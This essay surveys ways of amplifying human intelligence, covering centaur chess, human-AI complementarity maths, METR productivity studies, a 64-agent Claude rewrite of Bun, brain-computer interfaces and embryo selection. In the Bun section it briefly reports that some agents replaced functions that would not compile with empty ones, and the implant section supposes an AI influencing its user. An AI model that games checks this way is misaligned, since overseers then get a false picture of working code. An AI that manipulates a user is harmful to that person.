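### Engelbart's framework and the 1968 demonstration

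In *Augmenting Human Intellect*, a report for the US Air Force, Engelbart (1962) set out to increase "the capability of a man to approach a complex problem situation", understand it and solve it. This could mean solving problems faster, finding better solutions, or solving problems that had previously been too complex.

Engelbart wanted to improve how people think without changing the brain. He argued that people think as well as they do because they have language, tools, methods of working, and training in all three, and that improving one can change the others. To show this, he tied a pencil to a brick, which made writing slow and tiring, and asked how civilisation would have developed if people had never had anything better to write with. A machine that let writers rearrange old drafts instantly would make writing faster and also change how they composed.

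Engelbart also observed that people learn about the world and act on it only through limited sensory and motor channels. Implant developers hope to widen those channels, but he focused on organising what passes through them. He thought Ashby's idea of intelligence amplification suited his goal, because a person with better tools and methods would show more intelligence than the same person without them. He proposed starting with computer programmers, who could use each improvement to build the next.

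In December 1968, Doug Engelbart demonstrated his computer system to an audience in San Francisco. He edited text on a screen with a mouse, followed links between documents and worked on a shared screen with a colleague about 30 miles away. The computer stored, displayed and rearranged information, while the people did all the reasoning. According to the Doug Engelbart Institute's *Historic Firsts*, his research focused mainly on people's collective ability to deal with hard problems, rather than on technology. The demonstration showed that the tools worked, but it did not measure whether people solved harder problems with them.

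### Centaur chess

Chess was the first well-known test of a partnership in which the machine also did some of the thinking. Garry Kasparov lost a match to IBM's Deep Blue in 1997 and the following year introduced "advanced chess", in which each player could consult a chess program during the game. According to *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (2026), a review of chess research, the "freestyle" format emerged separately and let teams combine several people and several programs.

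The best evidence for these teams, which became known as centaurs, comes from eight freestyle tournaments held between 2005 and 2008. People, programs and centaurs could all enter. *Modeling the Centaur* (Shoresh and Loewenstein, 2024) reports that a centaur consistently took first place, even though the programs were already stronger than any human.

The people on these teams seldom contributed better chess moves. They usually decided which program to trust when the programs disagreed, as the economist Tyler Cowen recalled in *“Centaur chess” is now run by computers* (2024) on his blog, Marginal Revolution. They also saved the computer time by ruling out whole sets of moves, according to Business Insider's *Humans Are On The Verge Of Losing One Of Their Last Big Advantages*.

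It is harder to establish when humans stopped helping. Business Insider, citing an earlier post by Cowen, reported that as of 2008 a human with a computer was generally better than a computer alone in a 90-minute game, but that this was becoming less and less true. In 2024 Cowen wrote that engines had been too strong for the strategy "for years". These accounts place the change after 2008 and well before 2024, but they are an informed observer's judgements without tournament results, so the exact year is uncertain. Cowen added that choosing between engines had become useful again because modern ones work on quite different principles, but a program now makes the choice.

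Shoresh and Loewenstein simulated that choice to find out what it requires. They teamed Maia, a network trained to imitate human players, with Leela, a network that had learned entirely by playing against itself. Whenever the two proposed different moves, a "manager" picked one. The team played 1,000 games against a third program, scoring 1 point for a win and half a point for a draw.

| Player or manager | Average score per game |
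|---|---|
| Leela alone | 0.35 |
| Maia alone | 0.40 |
| Team, with a much stronger chess engine choosing | 0.50 |
| Team, with a manager trained only on results | 0.54 |
| Team, with a manager that could simulate the rest of the game | 0.80 |

The strong engine would have scored 0.94 playing for itself but was only a fair manager. It evaluated each move as if it would play the rest of the game, when the two weaker players had to. The manager trained on results was given the board but not the proposed moves, and it learned which player tended to do better in which positions. Knowledge of the two players mattered more than chess skill, which fits what the centaur players said about their own success.

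The advantage faded when Shoresh and Loewenstein replaced Leela with much stronger versions. Neither the engine nor the trained manager could then improve on Leela alone. The manager that simulated the game still could, by choosing Maia's move on rare but important occasions. The weaker player therefore still had something to offer, but no realistic manager could tell when. (Since Maia only imitates people, and a program did the managing, the experiment cannot show how well a human would have chosen.)

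### When a pair beats its better member

The same problem arises in any decision that a person and an AI make together. *Complementarity* means that the pair does better than either alone. Suppose they answer questions that each have two possible answers. The person is right 80% of the time and the AI 90%, and their errors are independent. The table shows the results for 100 questions, first with this AI and then with one that is right 99% of the time.

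| | AI right 90% of the time | AI right 99% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 72 | 79.2 |
| Only the AI right | 18 | 19.8 |
| Only the person right | 8 | 0.8 |
| Both wrong | 2 | 0.2 |
| Share of disagreements the pair must settle correctly to match the AI | 69% | 96% |
| Best possible score for the pair | 98 | 99.8 |

With the weaker AI, the two disagree on 26 questions. When they agree, discussion changes nothing, so the pair's score depends entirely on those 26. The AI alone gets 18 of them right. The person must therefore pick the right answer in more than 18 out of 26 disagreements, or 69%, for the pair to do better than the AI. If p is the person's accuracy and a is the AI's, the share q of disagreements that they settle correctly must satisfy

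q > a(1 − p) ÷ [a(1 − p) + p(1 − a)]

A person who always defers to the AI scores exactly 69% and adds nothing. Deciding by coin toss would lower the pair's score to 85, and always overruling the AI would lower it to 80. To improve on the AI, the person has to recognise some of its mistakes without rejecting too many of its correct answers.

A better AI makes this harder and less rewarding. When the AI is 99% accurate, the threshold rises to 96%, and even perfect judgement adds less than one correct answer per hundred, compared with eight before.

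Independent errors are also a generous assumption, because questions that are hard for an AI are often hard for people. Suppose that out of 100 questions, the AI gets 90 right and the person still gets 80, but the person is right on only two of the AI's ten mistakes instead of eight. They then disagree on 14 questions, of which the AI gets 12 right, so the pair must now settle about 86% of their disagreements correctly to match the AI alone. A useful partner needs different weaknesses from the AI's, so a person with modest skill but unusual information can help more than an expert who thinks much as the AI does.

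The calculation covers only choices between two answers. In writing, design or programming, the partners can divide the work and improve each other's contributions, so they can produce something that neither proposed at the start.

### What the trials found

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments that tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. They did better than people working alone, so the tools helped their users, but in many of the experiments AI alone did better still.

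When people were better than the AI, the two together generally did better than people alone, but when the AI was better, the combination generally did worse than the AI alone. *When Combinations of Humans and A.I. are Useful* (Clark, 2024) highlights an experiment on detecting fake reviews, in which the AI was right 73% of the time, people 55%, and people who made the final decision with the AI's advice 69%. If the errors people and the AI made on their own were independent, people settled about 60% of their disagreements with the AI correctly and needed to settle about 69% correctly to match its accuracy. In an experiment on identifying birds, people scored 81%, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%.

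Decision-making tasks showed losses, while content-creation tasks did significantly better. The published version, whose abstract appears in The Living Library, covers studies from January 2020 to June 2023, so the AI in them was much weaker than today's. Better AI should make it harder for people to improve on its decisions, but it may also let people and AI share more kinds of work.

Programming has provided most of the evidence since then. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial run in early 2025 by METR, a non-profit that measures the abilities of AI systems. Sixteen experienced open-source developers worked through 246 tasks on their own projects, and METR randomly assigned whether they could use AI on each. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. The developers had expected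 AI to save them 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved 20%.

The slowdown could plausibly have been anywhere from 2% to 39%, and it applied to people who already knew their code very well. A second experiment began in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial. METR (2026) reported in February that the returning developers finished tasks 18% faster with AI and the new ones 4% faster, but neither result was clearly different from zero.

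METR considers even these estimates unreliable, because the developers had become reluctant to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of developers said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided submitting work that AI could finish in two hours but would otherwise take 20. The experiment therefore missed many of the tasks on which AI helped most, and the real speedup was probably larger.

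Asking people directly avoids that problem, but people misjudge their own speed, as the first trial showed. In early 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, and the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Estimates of the increase in the value of their work were lower, at 1.4 to 2 times, perhaps because people use AI to do quick extra tasks that matter little. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more measures of value. METR could inspect the public work of two of them and concluded that both were exaggerating.

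### Whether a stronger AI makes a stronger team

If human-AI teams are a route to greater intelligence, a better model should make a better team. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot run in November 2026, randomly assigned participants either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5, both from Anthropic. Everyone had eight hours to make the same AI training program run faster. Participants with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speedup.

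An accidental experiment, by contrast, showed no clear benefit from a better AI model. On 12 June 2026 a US export-control order cut off access to Fable 5 for about two and a half weeks, and most of the affected programmers went back to Claude Opus 4.8. Yining Hua of Harvard compared 297 of them with 8,908 others, as described in Pipeline Mag's *A Better Coding Model Didn't Get Developers More Work Merged* (2026). Access to Fable 5 raised the share of proposed changes that developers merged into their projects within a week by only 1.4 percentage points, which could easily be chance. Five other model upgrades in 2026 also had no clear effect.

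Both results can be right. METR set a demanding problem on which any better solution counts, while Hua suggests that programmers mostly give AI work that the older model could already do. Hua's measure is weak, however, because the person who proposed a change also merged it in about 95% of cases. A Microsoft study found that developers who started using AI agents merged about 24% more changes than they otherwise would have. Engelbart would probably have recognised the pattern, because a new tool has limited effect until people change their methods and take on different work.

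Something close to Engelbart's plan to start with programmers is also happening inside AI companies. METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's research in 2026. Its main estimate, summarised in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), is that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, with 80% of the acceleration tentatively attributed to AI assistance. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders cannot fully check the estimate.

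A rougher estimate comes from the amount of code. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated that this implies more than double the effective output per researcher, if the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Some of his colleagues disagree.

### One engineer and 64 copies of Claude

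Some of the largest gains in 2026 came from one person directing many AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes moving Bun, a widely used tool for running JavaScript, from the programming language Zig to Rust. The original had 535,496 lines of code. Up to 64 copies of Claude worked at once, and after 11 days the new version passed every existing test. The computing would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's normal prices. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed a year, and says they would never have done it.

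He wrote very little of the new code himself. His contribution came in several forms:

- **The goal and the strategy.** He chose Rust because its compiler catches the memory errors that had plagued Bun, and decided to convert everything at once, keeping the structure of the original.
- **The instructions.** He spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to translate particular patterns, and Claude turned the discussion into a guide for the other copies. He then tried the process on three files before starting on all 1,448.
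- **The checking process.** For each piece of code, one copy of Claude wrote it and at least two others looked for faults. The reviewers saw only the change, without the writer's reasoning, and had instructions to assume it was wrong.
- **The corrections.** When copies began overwriting one another's work, he had Claude change their instructions. Later some of them replaced functions that would not compile with empty ones. He told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it.
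- **The final decision.** He read parts of both versions side by side, confirmed that the tests were really running, and merged the code.

The engineer and blogger Simon Willison (2026) called the project "an extremely sophisticated piece of agentic engineering". But it had an advantage that most work lacks, because Bun's existing tests let the agents find out whether they had succeeded. The tests made over a million individual checks and did not depend on the language Bun was written in. People had built them over years, and the tests may have contributed as much as anything Sumner did in those 11 days. They still missed some problems, and the team later found and fixed 19 faults that the rewrite had introduced.

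Nobody gave the same agents the goal and the tests without an expert supervisor, so Sumner's share of the result has not been measured. He works for Anthropic, which owns Bun, and had early access to Fable 5, so other engineers might not have matched his result. Still, the case shows that when an AI writes code faster than anyone can read it, a person can help by improving the process that produces the code. Sumner did this and left most individual lines to the agents.

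Choosing what to work on may be harder to hand over to AI. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) compared AI models with the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies but mostly failed to choose better questions. This resembles the division of labour Licklider proposed in 1960, in which people form hypotheses and machines work them out. Hall and Myers also mention broader tests in which AI was already better than human experts at judging what research to pursue, so the division may not last.

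### Skill loss

A person who supervises an AI needs enough skill to notice its mistakes. Relying on the AI may erode that skill, so the team could get worse even if the AI stays the same. If the accuracy of the person in the earlier example fell from 80% to 70%, the pair would have to settle 79% of its disagreements correctly to match the AI's 90% accuracy, up from 69%.

Trials show that AI can interfere with learning. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues gave high-school students in Turkey access to GPT-4 while they practised mathematics. Their practice scores rose by 48%, but in a later exam without AI they scored 17% lower than students who had practised without it. A version that gave teacher-designed hints instead of full answers raised practice scores even more and largely removed the harm.

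Adults learning a new skill can have the same problem. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin asked 52 programmers to learn an unfamiliar software library, some of them with an AI assistant. Those with the assistant were not significantly faster, and they averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, while the others averaged 67%. Participants who asked the assistant to explain things tended to learn more than those who had it write the code.

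There is less evidence that experts lose skills they already have. At four Polish clinics, doctors working without AI found precancerous growths in 28.4% of colonoscopy patients before the clinics introduced AI assistance and in 22.4% afterwards. The study was not randomised, so differences between the patients or a heavier workload could explain part of the drop.

Candelon, Kellogg and colleagues (2026), in *Are you a cyborg, a centaur, or a self-automator?*, distinguish people who work back and forth with AI throughout a task, people who keep some parts for themselves, and people who hand over the whole task. They argue that these habits have very different effects on performance and skill. Skill loss is therefore partly a design problem. But a tool designed to preserve a person's skill may take longer to use than one that simply gives the answer, so an employer with a deadline has a reason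 to choose the faster tool.

### The case for pro-worker AI

Some economists want AI companies to aim for amplification. *Why we must stop talking about artificial general intelligence*, a comment published in *Nature* on 21 August 2026, called for tools that "amplify human expertise and expand opportunity" instead of a race to replace people. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026) make the argument in detail in *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*. They call a technology pro-worker if it makes human skills and expertise more valuable by expanding what workers can do.

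Many tools help workers but still fail this test. A labour-augmenting tool makes people better at tasks they already do, but an employer may then need fewer workers. A capital-augmenting technology makes existing machines more productive, and an automating one takes over tasks. An expertise-levelling tool lets less trained people do expert work, as satellite navigation did for drivers who had not memorised London's streets. This helps newcomers but lowers the value of experts' knowledge. Acemoglu and colleagues conclude that only technology that creates new tasks is unambiguously pro-worker, because it creates demand for new kinds of human expertise.

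Acemoglu and colleagues do not expect the market to produce enough of it by itself. They blame poor incentives for employers and developers, the tendency to continue along an established path, and an ideology that favours automation. They consider nine policy directions, including tax reform, investment in health care and education, and legal protection for workers' expertise.

The economist Joshua Gans finds a paradox in their definition of pro-worker AI. Expertise is valuable partly because it is scarce, and a tool that gives it to many more workers makes it less scarce. Pro-worker AI would have to make a capability more common while also raising its price. New tasks can avoid this problem for a while because few people can do them at first. But Gans's objection concerns wages more than intelligence. A tool that made everyone a competent diagnostician would greatly amplify human ability,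 even if doctors earned less.

### Whether amplification turns into automation

A more serious objection is that amplification may be only a stage on the way to automation. The complementarity arithmetic supports this for any fixed task, since a better AI makes fewer mistakes for a person to catch, and those that remain are harder to recognise. This has already happened in chess, where people lost to programs, then helped programs by choosing between them, and finally lost that job to a program too.

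Bun shows how the same thing could happen to supervision. Sumner supplied the judgement, but Claude wrote the translation guide, built many of the workflows and edited them when he pointed out a fault. A later model could also learn from each of his corrections. A company that builds an excellent assistant for programmers will usually have built most of a system that can program without them.

Defenders of amplification can reply that work, unlike chess, does not have fixed rules and a single winner. When machines take over one task, people can move to another, as they often have before. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six leading models met the standard that the research group Epoch AI sets for its own employees, so people still have plenty to add. People also have information that no AI has been given, such as what a client really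 wants, and a partner with different information can help even when it is less intelligent.

This reply works as long as people learn the new tasks faster than AI does. If AI reaches general intelligence, it will presumably be able to learn most new tasks too, and the remaining human advantages will be narrow or temporary. Engelbart's approach could help people build such an AI sooner, as it seems to be doing at Anthropic, but that AI would not need a human partner to be generally intelligent.

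People may still want to make the final decisions, because they have to live with the results and can hold one another responsible for them. That is a good reason to keep a person in charge of an AI, even if the person doesn't improve the AI's answers.

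## Brain implants as a link between people and AI

Jarred Sumner directed his 64 copies of Claude through a keyboard and a screen. Elon Musk, who thinks such links are too slow, founded Neuralink in 2016 to develop brain-computer interfaces, devices that read signals from the brain or write signals to it. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, quote him as saying that Neuralink's long-term purpose is to let people be "symbiotic with AI", because "we have a bandwidth problem" and fingers can't keep up.

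Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a related argument in *The Merge* (2017). He expected AI to become smarter than people and feared conflict between two species that both wanted to be dominant. He thought a merge was "probably our best-case scenario", and wrote that it could involve electrodes in the brain or that people might "just become really close friends with a chatbot".

Musk's case for implants depends on three premises: the link between brain and computer is the bottleneck, a faster link would improve people's thinking, and people would still contribute something when paired with AI. Altman's argument depends less on speed and more on whether merging would give people and AI the same goals.

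### How an implant turns spikes into words

*Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) describes a man with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling movement. He was paralysed and his speech was very hard to understand, but neurons in his motor cortex still fired when he tried to talk. In 2023 surgeons placed four small grids there, each with 64 electrodes 1.5 millimetres long.

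Each electrode measures the nearby voltage 30,000 times a second. Software filters out slow changes and shared interference, then counts a spike whenever the voltage dips to 4.5 times its typical size. It also measures the signal's power at the frequencies of spikes. Every 20 milliseconds, the software produces two numbers per electrode, or 512 in all.

A neural network uses these numbers to estimate, every 80 milliseconds, which of 39 English speech sounds he is trying to make, if any. Language models then convert these estimates into the most probable sentence, using a vocabulary of more than 125,000 words. If the sounds fit both "ice cream" and "I scream", the models use the surrounding words to choose between them. The researchers trained the network on sentences they had asked him to say and on others he had confirmed as correct. Neural signals drift from day to day, so the software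 keeps retraining the network in the background.

The language models also make the mistakes more fluent. One sentence the man marked as incorrect included the phrase "access to the premium waters for the anna doll". *From Neurons to Conversation* (Khajehnejad, Habibollahi and colleagues, 2026) describes a trade-off between fluency and faithfulness to the neural evidence.

To move a cursor, he imagines moving his right hand. One decoder converts the resulting brain activity into the cursor's speed and direction, and another detects clicks. The electrodes are in the speech area of his motor cortex, but they pick up imagined hand movements well enough to control the cursor.

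### Speech and cursor results

The man used the system at home for more than 3,800 hours with no researchers present. He produced nearly two million words, at an average of 56 a minute, and kept a full-time job. With his earlier methods, a head-operated mouse and expert interpreters, he had communicated at six or seven words a minute. About 53% of his sentences came out exactly right, and he corrected another 13%.

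Accuracy was higher when the researchers gave him sentences to say. The system got more than 99% of the words right at 31 words a minute when he voiced them, and 96.5% right at 50 words a minute when he mouthed them silently.

Some earlier systems were faster but made many more errors. *A high-performance speech neuroprosthesis* (2023), by Willett and colleagues, describes a system that reached 62 words a minute with about 24% of the words wrong. *From deep brain stimulation to brain–computer interfaces* (2026) describes another that reached 78 words a minute with 25% wrong. *Toward Robust, Reproducible, and Widely Accessible Intracranial Speech Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2026) describes a third, which turns attempted speech into a synthetic voice about a second after the user begins. It reached 47.5 words a minute with a vocabulary of 1,024 words, and 90.9 when the user chose from 50 set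 phrases. The 90.9 figure is misleading because choosing one of 50 phrases conveys less than six bits of information, however many words the phrase contains.

A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question with equally likely answers. Zheng and Meister count five characters to a word and one bit per character, since English is so predictable that most letters add little. The conversion is therefore

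bits per second = words per minute × 5 ÷ 60

| Way of communicating | Words per minute | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|
| Speaking, at a comfortable pace for listeners | 160 | 13 |
| Expert typing | 120 | 10 |
| Implant, 25% of words wrong | 78 | 6.5 |
| Implant, 24% of words wrong | 62 | 5.2 |
| Implant, everyday use at home | 56 | 4.7 |
| Implant with streaming voice | 47.5 | 4.0 |
| Head-operated mouse | 6.3 | 0.5 |

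The table overstates the implants' performance because it counts wrong words as right. Its figures are also based on five bits of information per word. Matt Angle's *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces* puts speech at about 40 bits a second, which is 15 bits per word at 160 words a minute. Using that value would triple every figure in the table, but healthy speech would still be nearly three times as fast as the implant used at home.

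Cursor control is harder to compare. Card and colleagues asked the man to select squares in a grid of 196, where each correct choice conveys about 7.6 bits. He reached 2.9 bits a second, or one correct choice every 2.6 seconds. *Chronically Stable, High‐Resolution Micro‐Electrocorticographic Brain‐Computer Interfaces for Real‐Time Motor Decoding* reports a peak of 4.15 bits a second on a grid of 255 targets, using electrodes on the brain's surface. *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse* (2026) reports 4.8 to 6.4 bits a second for an ordinary mouse, but it used a different test and formula.

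An eye tracker, which needs no surgery, is a more direct comparison. On the grid of small squares, the man scored only 0.8 bits a second with the eye tracker, far below his score with the implant. With larger squares, he scored 2.6 with the eye tracker and 1.7 with the implant.

These results are a large gain for people who have lost speech or movement, but none of the systems in the table lets its user communicate faster than a healthy person can.

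### Companies and patients in late 2026

Neuralink's implant has 1,024 electrodes on flexible threads, which a robot sews into the cortex. Noland Arbaugh, who is paralysed from the neck down, received the first one on 28 January 2024, as Vance recounts in a *LIFE* article also called *The Merge*. More than 30 people have taken part in Neuralink's trials. On 25 November 2026 the company announced that the US Food and Drug Administration had approved a pivotal trial for people with ALS, the kind of study that can support an application to sell a device. The implant is still investigational, as Silverman notes in *Elon Musk's Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*.

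Other American companies have made different compromises between signal quality and surgery. Synchron's Stentrode sits inside a blood vessel, so it needs no electrodes in brain tissue, but its signal is weaker and less precise. Paradromics, Angle's company, favours electrodes in the cortex because they offer the highest data rates. Altman co-founded Merge Labs, which hopes to avoid implants in brain tissue by using ultrasound.

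Ultrasound could cover much more of the brain than electrodes. *Ultrasound imaging of the brain* (2026), from Aleph, another company working on ultrasound, estimates that 1,000 electrodes capture at most 0.001% of the brain. So far Aleph has published an image of blood vessels, taken through the skull. It plans to infer neural activity from blood flow, which takes seconds to respond, so such a device may suit slow changes in thought better than rapid typing.

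China has already approved a brain implant for sale, Neuracle's NEO, which reads signals from outside the membrane that covers the brain and uses them to restore hand movement through external devices. Regulators registered it on 13 March 2026, and a patient in Shanghai received the first commercial implant on 13 July, according to *China's BCI Tech Steps Out of the Lab* (2026). A second Chinese device for hand movement, from NeuroXess, entered a fast-track review that month, as Qi (2026) reported in *China's first subdural flexible implantable BCI gains fast-track approval pathway*. Around 120 people in China have lived with an implant for over a month, according to Yicai Global's *China's Brain–Computer Interface Sector Gains Momentum*.

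All these patients are receiving treatment for an injury or disease. MIT Technology Review's *With Neuralink, Elon Musk promises human-to-human telepathy* reported that Musk accepted when Neuralink launched that it would have to start with medical treatment. Medical use funds better electrodes and safer surgery, which enhancement would also need. But a successful ALS trial would not show that an implant benefits a healthy person.

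### The ten-bit limit

If slow fingers were the bottleneck, people should do much better at tasks that hardly use them. Zheng and Meister looked for such tasks. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor studies a scrambled Rubik's cube, then solves it without looking. A cube has about 2⁶⁵ arrangements, and one record-holder took 5.5 seconds to inspect it, so he absorbed

65 bits ÷ 5.5 seconds ≈ 12 bits per second

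This is close to the rate for typing. A champion at memorising shuffled cards took in about 18 bits a second, and a champion at memorising binary digits about 5. In nearly a century of such measurements, people have stayed close to 10 bits a second, while their senses gather about a billion. Zheng and Meister conclude that the limit lies in the brain, which seems to pursue only one train of thought at a time. They predict that Musk would communicate through his implant at about 10 bits a second, and suggest that he use a telephone instead.

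The neuroscientist Anthony Zador, who was not one of the authors, told Scientific American (in *The Unbelievable Slowness of Thinking*) that "no amount of neural engineering may be able to bypass" this speed limit. But nobody knows what causes it. A single cortical neuron can transmit about 10 bits a second, so no known shortage of hardware explains the limit.

The measurements would also miss a faster stream of thought that never affected behaviour, because they count only information that eventually does. In *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, Jiang (2026) considers such a stream possible and its size an open question, but still expects diminishing returns from better interfaces, because they speed up the expression of a goal more easily than the formation of the next one. For example, turning one face of a cube takes many precise finger movements but only one decision, and an implant that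 bypassed the fingers would not speed up the decision.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* (2014) that healthy people can get most of the benefits of an implant by using their eyes and hands with an ordinary computer, without the risk of brain surgery. He added that vision already delivers data very quickly, and the slow part is making sense of it.

In a typical exchange with a chatbot, speaking a 20-word question takes 7.5 seconds at 160 words a minute, and reading a 300-word answer takes 75 seconds at 240 words a minute. An implant that sent the question instantly would shorten the exchange by only 9%, and the user would still have to think about the answer.

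### Lower delay and thoughts without words

Defenders of implants can reply that delay matters more than the number of bits. A person steering a robot or playing a fast game benefits from every tenth of a second saved between deciding and acting. In principle, an implant could save time by detecting a movement while the brain is still preparing it. Current speech systems add delay instead. Card and colleagues' system shows words about a fifth of a second after the neural signals arrive, then typically takes another 1.8 seconds to settle on the final sentence. Faster software could reduce this delay, but an implant could still save a healthy user at most the short time it takes to move.

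A more interesting reply is that some thoughts are hard to put into words. Genetic Literacy Project's *Brain-computer interface* (2023) reports that Vikash Gilja of the University of California, San Diego, believes Musk imagines one person sending a mental picture directly to another. A witness could then send an image of a face instead of describing it. Extra electrodes might help much more with this than they do with speech.

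Zheng and Meister give a reason to expect less from such pictures. People feel that they see a whole scene in sharp detail, but they see sharply only near the centre of their gaze. If the same is true of imagined pictures, the picture received will be less detailed than the sender thought it was. An AI could fill in the missing detail, but the sender would have to check its guesses.

Jiang sees a broader problem with reading unspoken thoughts. The brain prepares words that a person decides not to say and actions that they cancel. An implant that recorded more activity would pick up more of these, and the user would have to confirm which ones they meant. Prediction can still help, as it does on a phone keyboard, but having to confirm limits the speed.

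Angle accepts that human decisions are slow and defends detailed implants for other reasons. An implant may have to record a lot of neural activity to extract a few reliable bits, just as a speed camera needs a sharp image to read the few characters on a number plate. He also argues that people care about experience as well as information, since reading about the Grand Canyon is not the same as seeing it. Angle's company is developing implants, so he has an interest in this conclusion, but his argument is a good one for implants that restore sight or movement. It does little to support Musk's argument, because Angle agrees that existing implants would be fast enough if only completing tasks mattered.

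### Writing to the brain

Reading an answer takes longer than asking the question, so an implant that wrote information into the brain could in theory save far more time than one that only read from it. The speech implants only read from the brain, but Jiang cites several working devices that stimulate it. Stimulating the part of the cortex that handles touch helped a person control a robotic arm, and stimulation can also treat epilepsy and Parkinson's disease. These devices produce simple sensations or correct abnormal activity, but they don't add facts or skills to memory.

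Restoring sight has proved difficult. Companies implanted electrodes in the eyes of blind people and drove them with signals from a camera, but Zheng and Meister report that all the patients remained legally blind and that the main companies went out of business. Neuralink's *Clinical Trials* page lists an upcoming trial of a visual implant. Inside BCI's *Neuralink is granted a US patent on a brain interface* (2026) describes a patent the company received in November 2026 for a design that places laboratory-grown neurons on the cortex, lets them grow into the brain and controls them with light. This design might avoid some of the damage that wires cause, but the patent does not show that it works.

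Writing knowledge into a brain is hard because a device would have to find the right synapses in a particular person and change them without disturbing what those synapses already store. Researchers do not yet know the brain's own rules of plasticity. The amount of data is probably not the obstacle. Zheng and Meister estimate that a person who took in 10 bits a second without sleeping for 100 years would acquire less than 4 gigabytes.

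Skills would also be difficult to transfer. Jiang uses the example of copying a pattern of brain activity from one pianist to another. The pattern would have to suit the second pianist's hands, muscles, senses, past experience and way of correcting mistakes, all at the same time. Stimulation might speed up practice by giving better feedback, but this is much more modest than downloading the skill. Jiang leaves open whether purely factual knowledge would be easier to write to the brain. *Brain-to-Language Decoding* (Yang, Duan and colleagues, 2026) places two-way exchange of thoughts last of five stages, which start with simple commands.

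### What the human half would contribute

Even a perfect link would leave the third premise in doubt. The evidence on human-AI teams showed that people find it harder to improve on an AI's answers as the AI gets better. A faster connection delivers a person's judgement sooner but does not make it more accurate. Bits per second also do not measure the quality of a decision. Angle makes this point by joking that Hamlet spent his whole soliloquy on a choice between two options.

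The link would help most if the person had information that the AI lacked and that was hard to type or say, such as their own preferences. An implant that detected doubt or discomfort could signal an AI to stop before the user had worked out why they felt that way. This would be a real contribution from the person, but it would come from their preferences rather than from greater intelligence.

Altman hoped that merging would put people and AI on the same team. But an implant carries signals, and sending them faster would not by itself make an AI act in the user's interest. The AI could also influence the user through the implant. In the same 2017 post, Altman admitted that he already found it very hard to resist what algorithms prompted him to do, even though they reached him only through a screen.

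## Raising human intelligence through embryo selection and gene editing

Genetic methods would improve the brain itself, so anyone who benefited would not need a device or an AI partner. One such method, embryo selection, is already sold to parents undergoing in vitro fertilisation (IVF), who choose among their embryos by predicted traits. *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection*, a 2025 essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, reports that the American company Genomic Prediction announced the first baby selected this way in 2021. Genomic Prediction offered predictions of disease risk only. Two other companies, Nucleus and Herasight, added predictions of intelligence in 2025.

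### Polygenic scores

Thousands of genetic variants each slightly raise or lower intelligence. To find them, geneticists compare the genomes and test results of hundreds of thousands of people. A polygenic score counts a person's copies of each variant and weights each count by how strongly the variant is associated with the trait, as Karavani, Zuk and colleagues (2019) explain in *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility*. The score predicts the trait but doesn't show what causes it, because many of the variants it counts have no effect themselves but lie near one that does.

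An IVF cycle typically produces about five viable embryos. A technician takes a few cells from each embryo's future placenta, reads the DNA and calculates the embryo's genetic score. The embryos differ because each receives a random half of each parent's DNA.

### What the best of ten embryos gains

The expected gain, compared with picking an embryo at random, is

gain = i × r × σ

Here i is the expected best of n random draws from a bell curve, in standard deviations, and for ten draws it is 1.54. The accuracy r is the correlation, among siblings, between the score and the true genetic value. The last term, σ, is the spread of genetic values among siblings. IQ has a standard deviation of 15 points. If genes account for half the variation in IQ, and half of that genetic variation occurs between siblings, then σ is 15 × √(½ × ½) = 7.5 points. For ten embryos, the formula gives

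perfect prediction: 1.54 × 1 × 7.5 ≈ 11.5 points

accuracy of 0.3: 1.54 × 0.3 × 7.5 ≈ 3.5 points

| Embryos | i | Gain at accuracy 0.3 | Gain at accuracy 0.6 | Gain with perfect prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.3 | 2.5 | 4.2 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 2.6 | 5.2 | 8.7 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 3.5 | 6.9 | 11.5 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 5.6 | 11.3 | 18.8 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 7.3 | 14.6 | 24.3 |

Doubling the accuracy doubles the gain, but a hundred times as many embryos only about doubles it.

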